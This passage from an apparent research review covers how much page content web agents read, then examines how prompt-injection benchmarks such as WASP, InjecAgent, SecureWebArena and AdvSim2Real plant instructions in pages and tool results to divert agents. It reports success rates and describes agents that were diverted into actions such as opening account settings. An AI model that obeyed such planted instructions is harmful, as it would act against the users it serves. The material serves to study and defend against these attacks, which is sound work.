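SeeAct, one of the agents in the first Online-Mind2Web tests, uses the same kind of filter but adds screenshots. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, tested a modified version on 90 Mind2Web tasks with 490 actions. It splits each page into sections and handles them separately, in three stages:

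1. **Prediction.** The model names up to five relevant elements in a section and describes the next action in words, or says that the section needs none.
2. **Grounding.** It matches the description to a specific element and operation.
3. **Selection.** It compares the actions proposed for the different sections and picks one.

The table gives the share of steps that were still correct at each point.

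| Model | Target among the relevant elements | Correct prediction | Correct grounding | Correct selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 70.2% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.2% | 52.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 56.6% | 49.3% | 36.5% |
| InternVL2 | 61.5% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-4o lost the most at the first stage. On about 26% of steps, the recorded target wasn't among the elements the agent considered relevant. It lost another 4 points at prediction, 7 at grounding and 9 at selection. These models are now old, but the method would work for any agent that records the same intermediate results.

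At the selection stage, the models made more mistakes when they had more proposed actions to choose from. They picked the right one 73.1% of the time on average with two actions and 56.0% with four. Pages that produce four plausible actions may simply be harder, but a change to the input also suggests that extra options reduce accuracy. When the researchers gave the models a written list of candidate elements, GPT-4o's grounding accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.6%, but its final accuracy fell from 54.3% to 51.0%. With the list, the models proposed an action for almost every section, including sections that needed none, so they had more wrong actions to reject.

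Many of the recorded errors weren't mistakes. Röder and colleagues sorted the errors from one Gemini 1.5 Pro run by hand:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2% |
| Real reasoning error | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Filters in a different order or used differently | 11.4% |
| Suspected fault in the task | 7.6% |

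The percentages are based on 79 errors, a small sample. But the first and fourth rows make up half of it, so scoring may explain many of the errors that the Mind2Web calculation attributes to the choosing model. The third row includes some errors caused by trimming, in which the agent couldn't tell two similar elements apart because the shortened HTML had dropped the details that distinguished them.

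### What happens when the same agent reads less

*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a popular example of the benefits of simpler observations, but it changed several things at once. It removed actions such as hovering and scrolling, added planning commands and simplified the page text, for instance by merging a link called "My Account" with a separate line of text that repeated its name. Together, these changes raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on WebArena from 16.5% to 43.1%, a result now of historical interest.

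Simplifying the text shortened the average observation by 14% and improved success on every type of site except GitLab. But the finished agent read about 2,930 tokens per step, compared with 2,210 for the original, because it received whole pages and no longer had to scroll. Shorter input therefore can't explain its overall gain.

In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) varied how much the main model read while keeping the model and its actions the same. Their agent uses a smaller model that receives the instruction and the numbered lines of the accessibility tree, then picks which lines to keep. They tested the agent on 381 WebArena tasks and on WorkArena L1, a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, such as sorting a list or ordering a laptop.

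| Main model | What it reads | WorkArena L1 | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Full tree | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tree cut off at the bottom to fit a 5,000-token limit | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Lines picked by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Lines picked by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full tree | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lines picked by GPT-4.1-mini | 52.7% | 39.9% |
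| Qwen3-235B | Full tree | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lines picked by GPT-5-mini | 38.2% | 21.8% |

The smaller models removed 50 to 63% of the text. Each success rate has a standard error of two to three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest gain is Qwen3's 11 points on WorkArena, which didn't carry over to WebArena. The shorter page may not be the only cause of that gain, because a second model that picks out the important lines also gives the first one a hint about what to do.

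Trimming can also remove something the agent needs. When GPT-4.1-mini chose which lines to keep, GPT-4.1 failed 15 WorkArena tasks that it had completed with the full tree, and Claude failed 18. The overall scores imply that GPT-4.1 also completed about eight tasks with the trimmed tree that it had failed with the full one, and Claude about five.

In one of the lost tasks, the agent had to order an iPad mini with a particular colour and storage size. These options appear only after a click on "Preview", and the smaller model had removed that button. The agent scrolled looking for them until it ran out of steps, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. In four other tasks, Claude could read the answer from a chart in one step when it had the full tree. The smaller model removed the chart's values, and Claude spent all 15 steps looking for them on other pages. Someone who saw only the actions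 might classify these failures as loops or bad navigation, although they began because the smaller model had removed a line the agent needed.

More aggressive trimming lowers success rates more clearly. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the *Read More, Think More* researchers, compares 11 ways of presenting or shortening HTML. The best compromise was a small program that keeps about a fifth of the page. With Qwen3.5-122B as the main model, it retained 84% of the original success rate on WorkArena and made each step 2.2 times faster. At that rate, an agent that completed half its WorkArena tasks with the full page would complete 42% with the shortened one. On WebLinx, a benchmark that scores single actions, the program retained 89% and was 3.1 times faster.

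Methods that look for words from the instruction can miss essential buttons, because a button's label may share no word with the task. The page content a program has to keep also depends on the site. On WebLinx the visible text mattered most, while on WorkArena attributes in the code, such as an element's current value, mattered more.

Giving the agent more page content can also help. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues compared accessibility trees, which averaged about 6,700 input tokens per step for GPT-5.1, with HTML, which averaged about 56,700.

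| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |

With more than eight times as much text, the stronger models did better and the weaker models did worse. GPT-5.1 gained more when it reasoned for longer, while gpt-oss-20b tried to use nonexistent elements much more often when given HTML. So the same page can be too cluttered for one model but useful to another, and a study of 2024 models is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

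But the HTML also contained layout information that the accessibility tree lacked, such as which element lies on top of another. With HTML, the stronger models made fewer clicks that an overlapping element blocked. The comparison therefore mixes the harm from irrelevant content with the benefit of useful content.

### Does repeated content cause errors?

Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that agents fail partly because they reread the whole page at every step. They say the accumulated text buries the original instruction and keeps the agent from noticing that it is going in circles. In their proposed design, a separate model reads the page and returns only the elements relevant to the task. The main model plans several actions from this short list, and the page is read again only after one of four signals:

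- The page's address changes.
- A new interactive element appears, such as a menu or dialog box.
- An action fails.
- The page changes for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a cookie banner appearing.

Gaur and Lane's example is an invented purchase of headphones, with 12 actions and six readings of the page. The paper includes no experiments, so it has no success rate to compare with an ordinary agent's. They also describe cases the signals would miss. A price may change without any new element appearing, or the agent may successfully select "Software" in a menu when the task calls for "Hardware".

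The ordinary agent in their example keeps every full page in its history, but the first agents tested on WebArena kept none.

*Read More, Think More* tests the claim more directly by giving models up to nine earlier observations in full, including repeated content. This improved success by 1.8 to 10.9 points across all nine combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models also tended to repeat the same action less often with more history. Losing access to earlier pages may therefore cause loops more often than rereading them does, at least in these tasks, which allow no more than 15 steps.

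Listing only the changes removed most of the repetition and kept most of the benefit. It did better than the full history in four of the nine combinations, worse in four and the same in one. Repetition costs money, but this experiment showed no sign that it causes errors. It might in longer episodes, where the history would be much larger.

Keeping selected content from earlier pages can lower an agent's success rate. When Yang and colleagues added selected elements from those pages to the agent's input, the average number of steps fell from 12.0 to 8.6, but success dropped by 3.2 points on the shopping tasks and 6.0 on the forum tasks.

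### A test that would isolate clutter

To find out whether clutter causes failures, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same task from the same saved state and change only the irrelevant content. If $o$ is the full observation and $o^-$ is the observation without that content, the effect of clutter is

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid o^-) - P(\text{success} \mid o)$$

None of the trimming studies above measures this. *FocusAgent* sometimes removes needed lines, and switching from HTML to an accessibility tree removes useful layout information.

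The second study by Enomoto and colleagues uses the most similar method, but it removes needed content. The researchers took successful runs, returned to a chosen step and deleted everything the agent had called relevant there. On WorkArena, they let the agent finish the task twice from that point. If both attempts failed, they looked for the smallest part of the deleted content whose removal still caused an error. This was usually a single item, such as the text of one button (80% of cases on WorkArena and 71% on WebLinx).

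The agent may need several items even when removing one of them is enough to make the task impossible. A form can't be completed without its "Submit" button, for example, but the agent also needs the fields. On WorkArena, only 81 of the 321 sampled steps passed the first test. On many of the others, the agent could apparently still finish the task without the content it had called relevant, so an agent's own account of what it used is a poor guide to what can safely be removed.

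A test of clutter could reverse the procedure:

1. Save a state on a website that researchers can reset, such as one of WebArena's.
2. Collect successful runs that take different routes from that state, and keep everything that any of them used.
3. Remove the rest, but leave the order, format and element numbers unchanged.
4. Run the agent many times with each version, using the same model and step budget.
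5. Add a third version that replaces the removed content with meaningless text of the same length.

The third version separates two possible causes. If the agent does equally badly with meaningless text, the length of the page is the problem. If it does better, the original content was distracting, perhaps because it included buttons that resembled the right one.

If the agent succeeds about half the time, the test would need roughly 1,600 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Scoring only the next action would require much less computation per attempt, but it would miss errors that the agent later repairs.

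Deciding which page content is irrelevant is the hardest part. An agent may use a menu it never clicks to confirm that it is on the right page, and this wouldn't be apparent from successful runs. If the agent succeeded less often without the supposedly irrelevant content, the most likely explanation would be that some of it had been useful.

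## Do security studies need episodes with many new observations?

Page content can do more than clutter an agent's view, because some of the people who write it may be attackers. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, existing benchmarks are poorly suited to studying attacks of this kind on browser agents. They say that Mind2Web and WebArena have short navigation and no clear line between the pages a user's task needs and the ones the agent should stay out of. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

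1. A planted instruction can reach the agent only through something it reads.
2. Every new observation is therefore a separate opportunity for an attacker, and its position in the episode may matter.
3. Some security questions require a comparison of many positions. They include how long an instruction's influence lasts, whether its effects come late, whether the agent recovers, and how many false alarms a defence raises over a whole task.
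4. Short episodes have few positions.
5. Without a marked boundary around the user's area, nobody can tell whether an agent is obeying a planted instruction or just wandering.

The argument works for some security questions and fails for others.

### An instruction has to be read before it can work

For indirect prompt injection, the first premise is true almost by definition, since an instruction on a page that the agent never opens has no effect. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated 51 candidate test environments for agents that call software tools, and kept only the 28 where an agent would come across a planted instruction during its task.

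Some attacks are exceptions because they begin before the episode. An attacker may corrupt a model's training data, or an agent with long-term memory may store something it reads today and act on it next week. The length of next week's episode is then unrelated to when the agent was exposed.

The simplest objection is that if one observation can carry an instruction, one is enough to prove that an agent is vulnerable. An agent that sends a private file to a stranger after reading a single email has a serious weakness, and a longer test would add nothing to that finding.

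But passing a short test is weak evidence of safety. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put an instruction in the first tool result of 20 short office tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed it. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval reaches 16.1%. If that were the true rate, an agent that read ten such instructions would obey at least one 83% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Claude answered some of the requests without calling any tool, so it never read the instruction in those trials.

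Attacks spread over several turns can also succeed where a single attempt fails. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.1% of single attempts and 21.5% of longer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1, while none of either kind succeeded against Claude 4.5. The longer attacks were also built differently, so the number of turns may not explain the whole increase.

### How risk adds up over an episode

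Let $c_i$ be the chance that the $i$-th new page contains a planted instruction, and $f_i$ the chance that the agent follows it. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ new pages diverts the agent is

$$P_n = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-c_i f_i)$$

The table compares two hypothetical agents. One has a 5% risk of being diverted on every new page. The other has the same risk on the first three pages and a 15% risk on each later page, perhaps because outsiders write more of the later pages or because the agent becomes easier to mislead.

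| New pages | Constant risk | Risk that rises after the third page |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 72.5% |

Researchers can't distinguish these agents using a benchmark with three-page tasks, however many times they run it. With ten-page tasks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after about 35 runs of each agent.

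The calculation can overstate the danger because many new pages contain nothing that an outsider could have written, so their risk is zero. An airline's fare table is new to the agent, for example, but usually only the airline can edit it. Security researchers should therefore count only the new observations whose content an attacker could write.

The number of separate sources an agent reads can also matter more than the number of pages, because pages are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker controls every page on one website in twenty, and the agent follows every instruction it reads. An agent that reads ten pages on ten different sites then has a 40.1% chance of being diverted, while one that reads ten pages on a single site has a 5% chance.

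### Does the position of an instruction matter?

Rashidi also planted instructions in later tool results and ran GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, 20 times for each position. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Position of the instruction | Followed | Reached but not followed | Never reached | Followed when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
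| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second, mostly because the agent often finished before it reached the attacker's instruction. Among the runs that reached it, the rates were 67% and 57%, a difference that could easily be chance because there were only seven such runs at the second position. The tasks needed only three tool calls, so they could hardly test the fourth and fifth positions.

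This matters for Rashidi's advice. Cleaning only the first result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That may be a reasonable shortcut for an agent that reads two or three results, but an agent that reads 30 would still have 29 unchecked, and the experiment gives no reason to think those are safe.

Mou and colleagues also found that, in longer tasks, instructions worked better when the agent met them early. Liu and colleagues, however, had more success on their longest tasks than on their shortest. The findings are compatible because the first concerns an instruction's position within a task and the second concerns the task's length. Together they are a good reason to measure position instead of assuming that every page is equally risky.

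### Lasting influence, delayed effects and recovery

To test whether an instruction planted on page three still affects an agent seven pages later, a researcher needs an episode of at least ten pages. An episode with $n$ new observations has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of an earlier and a later observation. Three observations give three pairs, at most two observations apart, while ten give 45 pairs, up to nine apart, which is enough to see whether an instruction's influence fades.

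*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that read text supplied by a seller. In longer conversations with simulated users, the seller's aim could keep shaping the assistant's replies after the user hesitated or objected, even when the user never agreed. A test that stopped after the first recommendation would miss this.

Delayed effects also cause trouble for defences. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that examines an agent's whole record and distinguishes runs in which the agent is fully diverted from those in which it is partly diverted or acts on the attacker's instruction later. A simpler baseline detector did far worse on the partial and delayed cases. A benchmark with episodes too short to show delayed effects would have made that baseline look much better than it was.

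Recovery also takes a longer episode, because the agent has to read the instruction, leave its task, notice or finish the detour, and return. A three-page episode may end before the agent gets that far. Returning to the task isn't always good for the user, because a finished task gives them little reason to check what else the agent did.

### A defence's false alarms over a whole task

Some defences use a detector to check each tool result before the agent reads it. If a single false alarm stops the agent, a small error rate per result becomes a larger one per task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on 339 harmless results from 97 tasks (about 3.5 per task) in AgentDojo, a security benchmark. The last two columns assume that alarms are independent.

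| Detector | Results flagged | Tasks interrupted | Predicted for 3.5 results | Predicted for 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 30.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 97.2% |

The predictions for 3.5 results are close to what happened, but predictions for long tasks are much less certain. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per result, Prompt Guard 2 would interrupt 45% of harmless tasks with 100 results. That rate is based on only two false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 2.1%, so the share of interrupted tasks could be anywhere between 7% and 88%.

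Alarms may also cluster in the same tasks, because a detector that is triggered by one kind of result will flag it every time. On a second benchmark, τ-bench, ProtectAI v1 flagged 5.1% of the results. If those alarms had been independent, they would have interrupted about 11% of the tasks, but they interrupted only 6.8%. A short benchmark therefore can't show how disruptive a detector will be in long tasks.

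Measuring this doesn't require a new long run for every detector, though. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, and researchers could do the same with recordings of long harmless tasks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of long-running agents, collected 320 successful harmless runs for each agent it tested, and researchers can use a collection like that to test many detectors.

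### The case for short tests

Many real tasks are short, such as looking up one price or renaming one folder. A benchmark of such tasks may represent most of an agent's use and still miss much of the risk. Suppose 90% of tasks involve two new pages, 10% involve twenty, and each page carries the same 5% risk of diverting the agent. The long tasks would then account for 42% of all diversions, and a company that tested only typical tasks would miss them.

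Short tests are also cheap. Rashidi ran 460 trials in about 25 minutes for less than $0.36, while one 100-step attempt at an *Odysseys* task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.50. Much of that difference comes from the choice of model, but longer runs cost more with any model. Low cost lets researchers try many attacks and repeat a test after every software update.

Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, however. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, warns against running four models on the same three tasks and reporting twelve independent results. The runs share the same pages and the same opportunities for an attacker, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ results come from each task and have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ results are worth about

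$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With twelve results, four per task and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 3.5. Corll's own study had only three or four independent tasks of the kind it needed, and further runs couldn't fix that. The money saved by short episodes is best spent on more tasks and more kinds of attack.

The most serious objection to long tests is that they mix up weakness to attack with plain inability. An attack succeeds completely only if three things happen:

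$$P(\text{attack completed}) = P(\text{read})\,P(\text{followed}\mid\text{read})\,P(\text{finished}\mid\text{followed})$$

Suppose a capable agent reaches the instruction in 95% of runs, follows it 30% of the time and then finishes the attacker's task 90% of the time. The attack would succeed in 26% of runs. For a weak agent with 50% at each of the three steps, it would succeed in 12.5%. The weak agent would look about twice as safe, even though it is more likely to follow the instruction once it reaches it.

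Something like this probably happened in *ToolHazard*. Five of the six kinds of attack succeeded less often against Qwen3-4B than against the larger Qwen3-8B. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker instruction-following. Qwen3-4B was also much worse at the users' own tasks.

Length makes the problem worse, because navigation errors add up and a weak agent may never reach an instruction on a late page. To account for this, researchers can record separately whether the agent read the instruction, followed it and finished the task. They should also run the same tasks without an attack. In the test websites that Liu and colleagues generated, the agent completed more than 90% of harmless tasks at every length, so getting lost can't explain much of the results there. This check would matter more on real websites, which are harder.

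### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A long episode can still be a poor test if nothing the agent reads affects what it does next. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences, collected up to October 2025. They call a task context-dependent if the agent has to choose an action based on something it finds along the way. "Book room 4, or room 5 if it's taken" is context-dependent, unlike "Send Anna this message".

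None of the five security benchmarks in the survey had tasks designed this way, so they couldn't reveal that 34 of the 41 defences can't handle such tasks without a person's help. For example, a defence might fix the agent's whole plan before the agent reads anything. If every task can be planned in advance, this blocks all attempts to change the plan without making the agent less useful. The defence would get full marks for both security and usefulness, yet an agent using it couldn't book the second room. The survey calls the result a "false sense of security".

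To test this, the researchers wrote tasks that require the agent to pick a value from a file, follow an if-then rule, compare numbers, or carry out instructions the user told it to look up. One defence very effectively kept GPT-4o-mini from using the wrong tool, but it also cut the model's success on harmless tasks to below 30%.

A task's length doesn't determine whether the agent's actions depend on what it observes. The room booking has this dependence but needs only two observations, the calendar and the booking form. An agent could visit ten pages from a fixed list without making any decisions. Ordinary web and desktop benchmarks contain many dependent tasks. In the shampoo search, the agent goes back to the list because the newest order contains no shampoo, and in some OSWorld tasks mentioned in the survey, it follows a configuration file. These short tasks may be better than the survey's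 security benchmarks for testing whether a defence leaves an agent useful.

### Telling a diversion from ordinary wandering

Agents often visit pages they don't need. If an agent looking for shampoo opens the account settings, it may be following a planted instruction or may have gone there by mistake.

Suppose 30% of ordinary runs include an unnecessary page, and a planted instruction diverts 10% of runs, whether or not they would have included such a page anyway. A reviewer who counts every unnecessary page as a diversion would flag 37% of the attacked runs, and nearly three quarters of those flags would be wrong. Automatic detectors make similar mistakes. Some of the false alarms in *DriftNet* came from harmless web tasks where the agent opened a site outside the user's known domains.

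Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing their test websites into a user area and a restricted area, joined by a single link. The user's task never requires that link, so following it is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. A boundary also reduces the number of runs needed. Researchers would need about 710 runs with the attack and 710 without to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 37%. If 10% of attacked runs crossed the boundary and no ordinary runs did, fewer than 100 of each would be enough.

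A study doesn't need a boundary if the attacker's goal is specific enough. Rashidi's program searched the agent's actions for a particular target, such as an address or file, and never found it in 20 runs without an attack. This kind of check detects completed attacks, and sometimes attempted ones, but may miss an agent that started to deviate from its task and then returned to it.

Some harmful steering never crosses a boundary. Wang and colleagues tested personal assistants whose task was to recommend something, and recommending the seller's product was within their normal permissions. The researchers therefore compared pairs of runs with the same task, user and options, changing only the seller's text. Across six simulated users, the text raised the share who chose the product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the environment. Paired runs measure the text's overall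 influence but don't show whether it decided any single choice. The fifth premise is therefore too strong, because a boundary is only one good way to recognise a diversion, alongside a specific target and a matching run without the attack.

### Which questions short episodes can answer

| Security question | Are two or three new observations enough? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a planted instruction divert this agent? | Yes, if the answer turns out to be yes | A way to recognise the diversion |
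| Does a defence stop known attacks that work immediately? | Yes | Many different tasks and attacks |
| Does a defence leave the agent able to act on what it reads? | Often | Context-dependent tasks |
| How likely is a diversion during a long task? | No | Separate risks for early and late pages |
| Does an instruction have lasting or delayed effects, and does the agent recover? | No | Several observations after the instruction |
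| How often will a defence interrupt long harmless tasks? | No | Recordings of long harmless tasks |

Short benchmarks are therefore poor tools for studying risks that build up or change during an episode, but they can still serve other security research. WebArena and OSWorld can support many useful tests if researchers add planted content and a way to detect when an agent has been diverted. Mind2Web's use of recorded pages is a more basic limitation than its length. Researchers can see whether a planted instruction changes the model's next predicted action, but the model never reaches the page that action would have led to.

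## Security tests with fixed and with adjustable length

In most of the security tests built on WebArena's websites, the length of an episode depends on the task, so researchers can't change the length without changing the task. Liu and colleagues built test websites that let researchers set the length directly.

### WASP: attacks on GitLab and a forum

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests agents on the GitLab and forum sites of VisualWebArena, an extension of WebArena with tasks that involve images. The user makes a simple request, such as adding a comment to a GitLab issue (a bug report or to-do item) or upvoting a forum post. The attacker is another user of the same site, who can write issues, posts and comments but can't change the layout, add pop-ups or edit what other people wrote. The attacker aims for real security breaches, such as deleting the user's project or changing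 the email address on the user's account.

Evtimov and colleagues use 12 attacker goals on GitLab and nine on the forum. They combine each goal with two user requests and two formats for the planted text, which gives 21 × 2 × 2 = 84 tests, 48 on GitLab and 36 on the forum. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) counts 168 tests. This probably includes a second version of every attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the user's request.

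The agent starts on the page that contains the planted instruction, so it is exposed without having to navigate. When Liu and colleagues ran WASP's harmless tasks, the agent took about seven actions on average, not counting the final `stop`. That figure includes clicks and typing within a page, so there were probably fewer page changes.

WASP also includes ordinary WebArena tasks without an attack, 37 of them according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). They are much harder than the requests in the attack tests. In the original experiments, agents completed 2 to 21% of WebArena tasks on these two sites, but 56 to 82% of the simple requests, even though the pages for those requests contained an attack.

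### Why weak agents can look safe

WASP measures two attack success rates. For the intermediate rate, GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack diverted the agent at any point. For the end-to-end rate, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The table shows results from the original 2025 experiments. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the fourth column assumes that every completed attack also counted as a diversion.

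| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | Share of diversions completed | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 | 14 | 19% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 5 | 10% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 3 | 7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 3 | 8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, in the same harness as o1 | 45 | 0 | 0% | 29.8% |

The attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of the tests, yet it looks perfectly safe by the end-to-end rate. It was also bad at carrying out the user's requests. Evtimov and colleagues call this apparent safety "security by incompetence". These models are now old, so their rates are of historical interest.

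In one run, the user asked GPT-4o to comment on a GitLab issue. The agent opened its profile settings, as the attacker wanted, but didn't make the profile public. It then tried to return to the user's request but could no longer identify the issue, so it failed at both tasks. This was partly because the harness showed the model only the current page, its address and the user's request.

An agent can also avoid harm without being cautious. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* points out that an agent may seem to resist an attack only because following it would be too much work. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that the agent can add WASP's standard comment without reading the issue's description, which contains the attacker's text. The paper's stricter version of the task makes the comment depend on that description. If the issue mentions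 critical data loss, the agent has to write that someone is working on it. Otherwise, it has to write that someone will reply on Monday. This is a context-dependent task, like the room booking described earlier, and it takes hardly any extra steps.

Low end-to-end success rates also make defences hard to test, because a useless defence will appear to stop an attack that almost never succeeds. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a system for restricting what a browser agent may do, therefore replaces the agent with 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's GitLab goals. Each script carries out the attacker's actions directly, as if the attacker had complete control of the agent. This tests the restrictions against an attacker who never makes a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would follow the attacker's instructions.

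More recent results still show frequent diversions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), attacks diverted agents with no special defence in 14.6 to 29.2% of the GitLab tests and 36.1 to 61.1% of the forum tests, depending on the model. These are intermediate rates, so they aren't comparable with end-to-end rates from other studies. The paper's proposed defence stopped all of WASP's fixed attacks, but an attacker who knew about the defence could try a different attack.

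### InjecAgent: two or three steps and no navigation

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents that call software tools rather than browse websites. It supplies simulated tool results, some of which contain an attacker's instruction. An episode takes two or three steps, too few to show lasting or delayed effects of an attack.

Results on InjecAgent now depend mostly on how strong the attacks are. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the benchmark's own fixed attacks with attacks from models trained to defeat a particular target. The table gives the highest success rate for each.

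| Target model | Fixed attacks | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |

Stronger attacks revealed a weakness without any extra steps, since the episodes were equally short in both columns. A developer who saw only the zeros might conclude that the test was too short to reveal a weakness, but making it longer while keeping the old attacks might have achieved nothing.

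An attacker's success also depends on which model it was trained against. An attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% of the time against that model but only 1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. A low success rate for attacks trained against a different model is therefore weak evidence of safety, however long the episodes are.

### SecureWebArena and RedTeamCUA

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covers more websites and more kinds of attack. It adapts six sites from WebArena and VisualWebArena: the shop, its back office, the forum, GitLab, Wikipedia and a classified ads site. Each site has 55 tests, 330 in total, and episodes are limited to 20 steps. Running nine models on every test gave 2,970 attempts.

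In two of the six kinds of attack, the user is the one with bad intentions. The other four come from the page, in the form of pop-ups, deceptive adverts, distracting elements or planted instructions. Ying and colleagues evaluate every attempt at three points:

- **First reasoning.** GPT-4o judges whether the agent's reasoning at the first step goes along with the attack.
- **Actions.** Human experts check whether the agent did anything unsafe during the episode.
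- **Outcome.** Records of the website's state show whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

The first measure suits attacks that the agent meets immediately. If the planted text were on the fifth page, the agent's reasoning on the first page would contain nothing about it.

Planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 0 to 46.67% of attempts, depending on the model, and pop-ups did so in 76.67 to 100%. The pop-up figures assume an attacker who can change the page's structure and appearance. WASP excludes such attackers, because someone who controls a shop's checkout page can steal card numbers without hijacking an agent. The pop-up results are therefore a poor guide to the risk on a well-run site where outsiders can only post text.

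Planted instructions did not succeed in any of 30 attempts against Aguvis, a model trained to operate screens, while pop-ups succeeded 76.67% of the time and distracting elements 50%. Aguvis may be bad at following any written instructions on a page, including an attacker's. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate for planted instructions could also be as high as 11%.

RedTeamCUA extends such tests to an environment that combines the web and the desktop. An agent there could read a forum post in the browser and then delete a file on the computer, which a test with only websites can't show. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RedTeamCUA has three web environments, uses only planted instructions and checks the results with a program. Its attacks are fixed in advance, as in WASP and SecureWebArena.

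Huang and colleagues built a benchmark to test how much this matters, with nine generated websites and an attacker that learns from earlier attempts. Across eight agents, the learning attacker achieved its goal in 20.36% of attempts, compared with 15.24% for a version that didn't learn. The agents completed 61.9% of the users' tasks without an attack and 44.4% with the learning attacker. The benchmark also records whether an agent caused harm and then undid it before the end, which a check of the final state alone would miss.

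### AdvSim2Real: many actions on one form

All 150 tasks in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) involve filling in forms. Episodes average 7.41 actions, about as many as in WASP, and the limit is 12. But the page already contains all the records and rules that determine the answer, so the agent can take seven actions and read very little new text.

Every form has two fields that must stay unchanged and two buttons the agent must never press, "Save draft" and "Reset all". During training and most of the tests, a language model simulates the website by predicting the page after each action. The first page never contains a misleading notice. The attacker watches the episode and chooses when to add one, so the position of the attack varies although the task is short. If the notice appears after the seventh action, the agent has at most five actions left to recover.

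Hashmi and colleagues trained a small agent against attackers that improved along with it. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed before and after training.

| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.89% | 81.33% |
| Attackers used in training | 48.07% | 57.48% |
| Kimi K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.00% | 30.72% |

These rates can't be converted into attack success rates like WASP's, because a task counts as failed whether the agent obeyed the notice or became confused, and Hashmi and colleagues don't check that the task is still possible after the attack. Fifty of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight others, so the results are less precise than they would be with 150 separate tasks.

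The next table compares the lengths of these tests. A blank cell means that none of the works discussed here gives a figure.

| Test | Typical length | Limit | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
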